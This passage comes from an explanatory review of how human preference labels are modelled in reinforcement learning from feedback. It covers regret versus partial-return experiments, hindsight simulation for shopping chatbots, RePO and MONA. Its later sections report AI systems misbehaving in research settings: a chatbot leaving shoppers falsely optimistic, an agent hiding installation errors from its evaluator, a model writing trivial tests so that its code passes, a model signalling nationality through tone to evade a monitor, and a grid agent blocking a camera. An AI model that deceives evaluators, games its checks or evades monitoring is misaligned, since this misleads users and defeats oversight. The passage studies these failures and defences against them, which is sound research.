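| Question | Partial return | 9/9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes | More often |
| Question | Regret | 9/9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | No | More often |
| Question, task with chance | Change in expected return | 10/10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | No | More often |
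| Question, task with chance | Regret | 10/10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | No | Mixed |

### Showing people the numbers

In the first experiment, one group saw each segment's partial return and another saw its regret. The regret display gave the best possible score from the start, the best possible score after the moves shown, and the difference between them, labelled "opportunity cost". All three groups answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" for 35 to 50 pairs. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but both displays shifted their answers significantly.

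The display spares the labeller from estimating anything, but the researchers could calculate regret only because they had set the rewards themselves. A program that needs labels does not yet know the reward function, so it cannot do the same. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore present the experiment as a proof of concept. A program could display regret calculated from its current guess at the reward function, but labellers who followed the display would just confirm that guess.

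### Teaching people to calculate

The second experiment used training instead. People in the partial-return group learned to add up the "score so far". Those in the regret group also learned to work out the most the van could still earn and add this to the score so far to get the "biggest possible final score". Both segments in each pair started in the same place, so ranking them by this total is the same as ranking them by regret.

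Both groups worked through some example calculations with feedback and practised on 18 pairs, 12 of them with feedback. They then labelled 50 new pairs without help. The partial-return group answered "Which path has the highest score so far?" and the regret group answered "Which path has the highest biggest possible final score?" The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?"

Training shifted each group's answers towards its target model. The regret group's answers led to better learned rewards, but the partial-return group's led to worse ones, even though they fitted the formula better than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the missing zero point. They had generated most of the segments from random moves, so few pairs included a segment that reached the destination early. When they added 50 such pairs, with labels calculated from the true rewards, learning with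 partial return improved for every group.

The regret group also agreed more with the rule they had been taught. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), they rated it 6.3 on average, while the partial-return group rated theirs 4.2. Training people to judge by partial return therefore means teaching them to give some answers they think are wrong.

These results are less certain than the significance tests suggest, because each group had only ten people and the tests compared hundreds of individual answers, about 50 from each person. The researchers also excluded 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups, mostly for poor understanding or attention, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The people left in the three groups may therefore have differed in ability.

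Training of this kind tells people which quantity to judge. It may also improve their estimates of that quantity, but the experiment can't separate the two effects. On a small map, someone who knows the rewards can find the best route by counting moves, but learning the definition of regret doesn't help a weak chess player find the best move. The trainer also needs practice tasks for which somebody has already worked out the optimal values.

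### Taking the training to a new task

In practice, the trainer doesn't know the reward function for the task that matters, so people would have to train on a different task. The third experiment tested this. After the same training in the delivery game, people learned the rules of a space game on another grid. Each move lost them 5 points, or 15 through an asteroid field, and a gold nugget earned them 3. They then compared segments from the space game.

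Partial-return training carried over to the new task, but regret training made no measurable difference to people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. In a survey afterwards, the regret group reported more difficulty concentrating than the partial-return group (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale). They also rated themselves worse at calculating the quantity they had been taught (4.6 against 6.0), although they agreed more with their rule. In the second experiment, where people played only one game, the groups did not differ significantly in their answers about concentration and calculation.

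Another explanation the researchers give is that untrained people's answers already fitted the regret model fairly well, which left less room for improvement. The figures support this, since people without regret training already reached 73% agreement in the space game, close to the 75% reached by people with it in the delivery game. If about 75% is the most that such training can achieve, it could have added only about two percentage points in the space game.

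Both explanations may be partly right, and neither is encouraging for harder tasks. If mental load was the problem, it would probably be worse in a task more complicated than a small grid. If people were already doing as well as they could, the training did not improve on their intuitive estimates. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculation, but have not tested this.

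The program still learned near-optimal behaviour more often from the regret group's answers than from the control group's. This is hard to explain, since the regret group's answers fitted the model no better. The researchers compared the learned rewards using graphs, without a statistical test, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Changing only the question

Changing the question is the easiest remedy. In the fourth experiment, the control group again answered "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked a second group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgements by partial return, and a third group "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgements by regret. They had proposed several wordings and chosen between them by a vote.

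The question about immediate outcomes shifted answers significantly, but much less than training had. This fits the report by Ibarz and colleagues that their contractors did not follow a similar instruction. The question about decision-making had no significant effect.

The fifth experiment used the version of the game with random tunnels, where a good decision can have a bad result. To encourage people to judge by the change in expected return, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" This did not significantly shift answers towards the expected-return model, but it did significantly shift them towards the regret model. The question about decision-making, which the researchers had designed for regret, again had no significant effect. People may therefore not understand a question as its designer intended.

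A question can specify whether labellers should judge the result or the decision, but it can't show them what the best decision was. Asking only about immediate outcomes makes that estimate unnecessary, but labellers then have no basis for judging most segments of a chess game.

### Judging after the consequences

Another approach is to show people what happened next, so they don't have to predict it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to chatbots that give advice. A shopper who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the guess depends partly on what the chatbot said. Training on such ratings therefore rewards the chatbot for making people too optimistic.

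Here the agent can create false beliefs in the labeller, and training encourages it to do so, whereas in the corridor the labeller held false beliefs before seeing any clips.

The researchers' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, uses a language model to simulate the customer's decision and its consequences, and the evaluator judges the conversation after seeing them. The model can simulate the consequences of a given choice without having the conversation as input. In that case, the chatbot can't improve the predicted outcome of a purchase by describing the product more favourably.

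A simulation also has to stop somewhere. If it covers $N$ further steps, the rewards it leaves out can change the difference between two options by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, simulating 50 steps reduces this limit from 9 to 0.05. At 0.99, it falls only from 99 to 60, so tasks with lasting consequences need long simulations. The formula covers what the simulation leaves out but not what it gets wrong.

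Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly on an online shop with three versions of each product. The chatbot could see eight features of each version, some marked as unspecified, but the customer had to ask about them. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution and want the cheapest one. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

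A large language model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations, providing 10,000 training comparisons for each task. In the standard version, it judged straight after the conversation, while in the hindsight version it first learned whether the product it had bought met its requirement. A small language model trained on the immediate judgements received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average score was −0.71. Training on the hindsight judgements instead lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised the score to 0.18.

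The researchers then trained another small model in both ways and tested the two versions on 200 people. Each person had one shopping task and received answers that one version had written in advance. Participants rated the service after making their choice, and again after buyers had learned whether the product was suitable. Buyers could then return it, which the researchers counted as regret.

| Training | First rating (1–5) | Second rating (1–5) | Average score | Regretted the purchase |
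|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgements | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Judgements with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so people could not tell at the time which chatbot was giving them bad advice. This is strong evidence that hindsight helps when people can easily recognise a bad outcome. But the participants only tested the finished chatbots, and a language model made all the training judgements.

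### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues tested how much the quality of the simulation matters by replacing the large model with the small one they were training. The small model predicted outcomes less accurately, but the resulting score was 0.12, close to the 0.18 with the large model and far above the −0.71 without hindsight. This is encouraging, although the simulated outcome was simply whether a product had a particular feature.

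The researchers argue that a chatbot has no reason to exploit the simulator's mistakes, because its words don't influence those mistakes. This rules out one kind of manipulation, but a chatbot could still earn better judgements by steering people towards products that the simulator overrates. In the corridor, a simulator with the mistaken labeller's map would show an agent in cell 0 stepping left into the goal. Segment B would then seem to reach the goal in three steps, and segment A in five. A labeller who trusted the simulation would prefer B 88% of the time, like the labeller with the wrong map.

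The simulator also has to predict what people will do. In ten scenarios, Liang and colleagues found that their simulated customer always preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people, and that its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Later studies of simulated users found larger errors. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in 2,790 sales conversations. After a sales pitch, the simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time and the real ones 45%. The simulation was least accurate for customers who decided not to buy, whom a pushy chatbot could harm most.

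*Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested how well agents helped real people in the United States with tasks. The agents succeeded with real people 31% of the time on tasks where they never succeeded with simulated users, but with only 39% of real people on tasks where they succeeded with 60% of simulated users. Neither study trained a model with hindsight, but both suggest that simulated people can be systematically wrong.

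Even an accurate simulation of what happens after a choice can still omit what would have happened after the best one, which is needed to judge the choice by regret. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two products had them, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so the outcome looked good, and the customer never learned that they could have saved $180. Liang and colleagues also tried a version that revealed everything about the products, which is possible in a simulated shop but not in most real decisions.

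Using real outcomes would avoid the simulator's errors. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that a single judgement can mislead when the consequences take time to appear, and recommends methods that track how people's judgements change. But someone then has to wait for the consequences and live with them. Liang and colleagues chose simulation partly because exposing people to the results of bad advice is practically and ethically difficult.

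### Watching behaviour to its end

When a task is short, the labeller can watch all of it. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, did this for ambiguous questions, such as one about "football" that could refer to either of two sports. A labeller who sees only the first reply may prefer a confident answer over a request for clarification, because the answer looks more complete. Zhang, Knox and Choi instead simulated the user's reply and the model's next answer, and labelled the first reply by whether the user ended up with the answer they wanted.

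With three language models, this improved a combined measure of how complete and correct the answers were by 4–5%, compared with labels based on the first reply alone. Nobody had to judge how promising a clarifying question was, because the conversation ended one exchange later and the dataset contained the answers that different people had expected.

Longer tasks take people more time to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that, except for very short clips, the time people needed was roughly proportional to the length of the clip. At about four seconds each, the 700 comparisons for one of their robotics tasks would take about 47 minutes. If each comparison involved two complete five-minute runs, watching them all would take about 117 hours. Fewer comparisons might be enough, but a single comparison of two long runs doesn't show which of their many steps made the difference.

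The agent in these runs doesn't have to be good at the task. If a beginner in the corridor takes six steps to get from cell 4 to the goal, the labeller sees all six, and the program can learn what the steps and the goal are worth. It can then work out the three-step route. But at least one run has to reach the goal, or the labeller won't see an example of success.

Full-length comparisons therefore come closest to removing the need for an estimate, provided the task ends and people can recognise a good result, as in chess. A proposal for safety research may meet neither condition, because somebody would have to carry out the research and then decide whether it had made anything safer.

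### Showing labellers the agent

Dandekar and colleagues recommend the easier remedy of showing labellers what the current agent can do. In their self-driving study, a single video was enough to change people's preferences. Developers could alternate between collecting comparisons and training the agent, and show labellers a few examples of its latest behaviour before each round. The only extra work is running the agent. Developers could also describe its known limitations, such as a car's unusually wide turning circle, but not every labeller would understand what these imply.

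The example videos must be representative, because whoever selects them has some control over the labellers' estimates. Dandekar and colleagues warn that a developer could use the same method to manipulate labellers, for instance by hiding the agent's failures so that the labellers prefer riskier behaviour.

With this remedy, the labeller still has to make the estimate, but it is easier. Someone who has watched the beginner in the corridor can predict, without knowing the best route, that it will wander on its way to the goal. However, a program that assumes the regret model would misinterpret the resulting preferences, as in the cliff road example.

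The videos also show the agent as it is now, whereas Dandekar and colleagues' theory requires labellers to predict how it will behave after training, which the researchers acknowledge is difficult. Each time the agent improves, labellers need new videos, and their earlier answers still reflect their opinion of a weaker agent.

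## How does the assumption enter the training of language models?

When developers train a chatbot from preferences, they usually show a labeller a conversation and two responses to its latest message, and the labeller picks the better one. The program treats each whole response as a single step. It uses the usual logistic rule to learn a score $g(s,a)$ for giving response $a$ in conversation $s$. The developers then train the chatbot to give the responses that score highest. ChatGPT and Llama 2 were both trained this way.

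The steps that matter here are the turns of the conversation. The chatbot writes each response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the training algorithm may treat each token as a step too. But the user says nothing until the response is complete, so *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* regards treating tokens as steps as only a way of finding a high-scoring response.

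### Two readings of one score

Developers normally call $g$ a reward. If it is one, the best response is the one with the highest value of

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s')\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s'$ is the conversation after the user has replied. But the chatbot learns to pick the response with the highest $r(s,a)$ alone. In general, this is the best choice only if $\gamma$ is 0, which means that nothing after the current response counts. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* describes this as an unexplained decision, since people often send a chatbot several messages in a row.

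If labellers judge by regret, the same score is the optimal advantage, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. Since $V^*(s)$ is the same for every response to the same conversation, the response with the highest advantage also has the highest $Q^*$, so picking the highest-scoring response is correct for any discount factor. The program and the chatbot stay the same, but the developers no longer have to assume that later turns don't count. Knox (2023), in *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, suggests that this accidental match helps explain why the procedure works so well.

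This reading requires labellers to judge each response by how the conversation could continue after it. Suppose a user asks a question with two equally likely meanings. A right answer has a reward of 1, a wrong answer −1, and having to clarify the question −0.2. Answering at once is worth 0 on average. Asking what the user meant leads to a right answer, so it is worth 0.8 in total. A labeller who considers only the immediate reward will prefer the quick answer (0 against −0.2) 55% of the time, while one who judges by advantage will prefer the clarifying question (0 against −0.8) 69% of the time. But a labeller who wrongly expects the chatbot to misunderstand the clarification and still be wrong half the time will value asking at only −0.2, and will again tend to prefer the quick answer.

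Knox hypothesizes that people who label chatbot responses judge them by regret. The main evidence is the delivery study. A similar test would be hard to run on conversations because nobody can calculate optimal values for them.

### When the readings differ

If the conversation ends after one response, there is no later reward, so $Q^*$ equals $r$. The advantage is then the reward minus a fixed amount for that prompt, so both readings rank the responses in the same order. The rankings also match if later turns would go equally well whatever the chatbot said.

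The readings differ when labellers compare stretches of conversation that contain several responses. Knox points out that with a discount factor of 0, the partial return model counts only the first response. In the example above, it would score a clarifying question followed by a perfect answer at −0.2. The regret model adds up the advantages of both responses and scores the exchange at 0, the highest possible score.

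They also differ when developers want a model to learn from the results of a whole conversation or a long task, such as repairing a program. If the scores are rewards, adding them up over all the steps makes sense. Exact advantages would also be safe to add up, but comparisons between responses to the same message don't determine which score counts as zero. If every learned score were 1 too high, the chatbot could collect reward forever by asking pointless questions, like the agent that paced back and forth in the corridor.

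*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* suggests that developers who want a reward for whole conversations should fit one with the regret model. But it acknowledges that repeatedly calculating optimal advantages is still a research problem for tasks as complex as conversation.

### A regret method for language models

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* avoids that calculation by training the model directly, as Contrastive Preference Learning does for robots. Its method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), adapts the score that Cho and colleagues used in Policy-labeled Preference Learning. For the next piece of text $o$ after the text so far, $q$, the score is

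$$-\text{regret} = \alpha\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(o \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)} - D(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, $\mu$ is the model that wrote the response, and $\pi^*$ is the ideal model, which the model in training gradually approximates. The logarithm is high when the ideal model is more likely than the original one to write this piece of text. It is also the score in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward function.

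$D$ measures how far the writer's later choices depart from the ideal ones, as in Cho and colleagues' method. The program estimates $D$ from the rest of the response. If the writer gave each later piece a probability of 0.6 and the model in training gives it 0.3, the score falls by $\alpha \log 2$, or about $0.69\alpha$.

The paper justifies this score with findings from psychology. People who judge an unfinished piece of reasoning imagine how it will continue and compare that with what the writer could have done instead. The paper points out that their preference can reverse if they imagine a bad continuation rather than a good one, but the formula has no term for what a particular labeller imagines. Like Cho and colleagues' score, it requires labellers to know both the best possible continuation and the one the writer would actually produce.

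The experiments don't test whether people can do this, because none of the labels came from people. For general questions, the language model GPT-5-mini scored four complete responses, and the program paired the best with one of the others. For maths problems, a program checked the answers. These are some of the results for two small models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters:

| Test | Model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
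|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (general questions) | 1.7 billion | 23.9% | 34.7% | 36.6% |
| Arena-Hard (difficult requests) | 1.7 billion | 23.4% | 30.4% | 27.1% |
| Arena-Hard (difficult requests) | 4 billion | 44.5% | 63.9% | 60.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1.7 billion | 77.3% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| MATH (harder maths) | 4 billion | 56.7% | 67.4% | 65.5% |

The first three rows show how often another language model preferred the trained model's responses to those of a fixed opponent, and the last two show the share of correct answers. RePO clearly beat DPO, but it did about as well as KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), which learns from single responses labelled good or bad and does not model foresight. For the maths tests, the researchers tuned the training settings only for RePO and trained it with ten times the learning rate of the other methods. RePO therefore seems to be a useful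 training method, but its results are weak evidence that preferences between responses reflect regret.

Another experiment did find a difference in how the methods treat incomplete solutions. The researchers cut the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct maths solutions and added comparisons that ranked the complete solution above the shortened one. This raised DPO's GSM8K score by about 5 percentage points on the smaller model but hardly changed RePO's, perhaps because RePO had already learned to prefer complete solutions.

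### Evaluators who cannot see everything

An agent that uses software or searches the web does much of its work out of sight, so people who evaluate it must guess what has already happened as well as what will happen next. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the effects of preference training in this situation. The paper assumes that an evaluator sees some observations, forms a belief about the whole sequence of events behind them, and prefers the option with the higher expected return under that belief. The same mathematics could cover an unfinished task by treating the future as another thing the evaluator cannot see.

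In one of their examples, an agent has installed one program, which is worth 1 to the user, and can try to install a second. Success would raise the total to 11 and failure would lower it to −4. The agent can also run the installation with error messages switched off, but then failure would lower the total to −5. If the installation works half the time, trying with errors visible is worth 3.5 on average, trying with errors hidden is worth 3, and stopping is worth 1.

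The evaluator sees only a log, and a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping. If the evaluator thinks the two are equally likely, such a log seems to be worth −2, halfway between the 1 for stopping and the −5 for a hidden failure. That is better than the −4 for a visible failure. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 4.5 on average, against 3.5 for trying openly, so the agent learns to hide them. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to believe that such a log had a more than 83% chance of coming from a hidden failure.

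With unlimited comparisons, standard training favours whatever looks best to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues prove that if this differs from what is truly best, the agent must show at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, it makes the evaluator overestimate its work more than they would otherwise. In overjustification, it gives up real value to stop the evaluator underestimating its work. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

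A program that is given the evaluator's beliefs can do better, but it may still lack information. The researchers tried four versions of the installation tasks in which standard training chose the wrong behaviour. Accounting for the beliefs led to the best behaviour in three, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the program can learn only an average value for the two cases from the evaluator's answers. It might then wrongly infer that success with errors hidden is extremely valuable. The researchers prove that when the answers leave no such ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred returns.

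People cannot realistically form beliefs about every detail of a long sequence of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* describes their beliefs in terms of a few features they care about. In its coding example, the features are security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code is valid. An evaluator reviews four pieces of code and notices no security flaws, although one valid piece contains one. Their feedback therefore contains no information about how much they dislike security flaws, and is even consistent with liking them.

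Adding one piece of code in which the evaluator does notice a flaw solves the problem. Suppose the evaluator values valid code at 3 and a flaw at −5. They score the code with the missed flaw 3 and the code with the noticed flaw −2. A program with a record of which flaw they noticed can calculate that a flaw is worth −5 and correct the mistaken 3 to −2. If the program is instead built on the assumption that the evaluator notices everything, the two scores contradict each other.

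Someone still has to know which flaws the evaluator noticed. The paper shows that a broader model can replace an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs, as long as the broader model can represent both the true returns and the evaluator's feedback, and the feedback leaves no ambiguity within that model. The paper proposes building such a model from the internal representations of a large language model, but doesn't test this.

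### Checking the final result

Automatic checks remove the need for a forecast. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code to see if it works. In the corridor, a sensor could detect when the agent reaches cell 7. An agent trained on that signal would learn about the wall by bumping into it, regardless of what anyone believed about the map.

Developers can also use such checks to score unfinished work. A program has the model complete a solution several times from the same intermediate step and counts how often the answer is right. If six out of eight attempts succeed, the step scores 0.75. The score measures how likely the current model is to succeed from that step, so no person has to estimate it. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* objects to treating this score as a reward for the step, because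 it depends on how the work continues. That risks confusing reward with value, which is what the score estimates.

The larger limitation is that many tasks have no reliable check. Examples in the same paper include safety-critical decisions, customer service and some kinds of teaching. Proposals for safety research also lack a reliable check.

Training on final results rewards any strategy that passes the check, including ones nobody anticipated. This helps when the check measures exactly what people want, as in Go, where AlphaGo won a game with a move that top players at first thought was a mistake. But when the check is incomplete, the agent can learn to exploit what it misses.

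### Approving each step in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, took the opposite approach and made the agent depend on an overseer's forecasts. In their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent ignores all later rewards. This is the discount factor of 0 that chatbot developers had adopted without explanation, but here it is deliberate, and the overseer is expected to look ahead on the agent's behalf.

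MONA is meant to prevent plans in which an early step sets up a later trick. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the early step for making the trick possible, even if no overseer notices the connection. MONA does not reward the early step for the trick unless the overseer approves of that step in advance.

The Google DeepMind researchers compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model rewarded tests for being correct, but not for being thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then wrote code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on thorough tests that it had not seen.

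In another task, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided each case from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but called the same figures a cause for concern when the researchers changed only the nationality to English. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as was possible without using that information.

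The third task was a small grid, monitored by a camera, in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so that it could be rewarded for pushing in both, but the MONA agent did not learn to do this.

### How good do the overseer's forecasts have to be?

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the camera task by adding random noise to accurate forecasts calculated from the intended behaviour. The agent did the task less reliably as the noise increased, but even with a lot of noise, they could still find a planning distance that let it succeed without blocking the camera. This is encouraging, but the errors were random. An overseer who shared the labeller's mistaken map of the corridor would approve of each step towards the wall, and a MONA agent would go there.

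The overseer doesn't have to estimate the optimal value. In the safest version of the method, they judge whether an action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. This is easier to judge, but it rules out actions that only a more capable agent could make use of. In a less restrictive version, they judge how useful the action would be if the agent carried on, which still requires a forecast but not a complete plan.

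Replacing the forecast with an observed result can bring the original problem back. In the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from the rewritten text. The model in training again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because doing so influenced the copy's decisions. They therefore advise against approval that depends on outcomes, and criticise the hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues proposed for chatbots. Hindsight feedback helps when a single response misleads the evaluator, while MONA is meant for a series of steps that together exploit the evaluation.

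MONA doesn't prevent a trick that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that just listed the expected answers to its tests. It could also, in principle, persuade the overseer that a bad action was good.

The main drawback is that the agent will not learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent would probably never have found AlphaGo's surprising move. They intended the method for more capable systems whose bad behaviour people might not detect. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought monitoring those systems and correcting bad behaviour would be enough.

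Neither MONA nor RePO has shown how well people can judge the steps of a long task. Both of MONA's language-model tasks had only two steps, and language models provided the judgements used in place of an overseer's foresight. RePO's labels were comparisons between complete responses to a single prompt.
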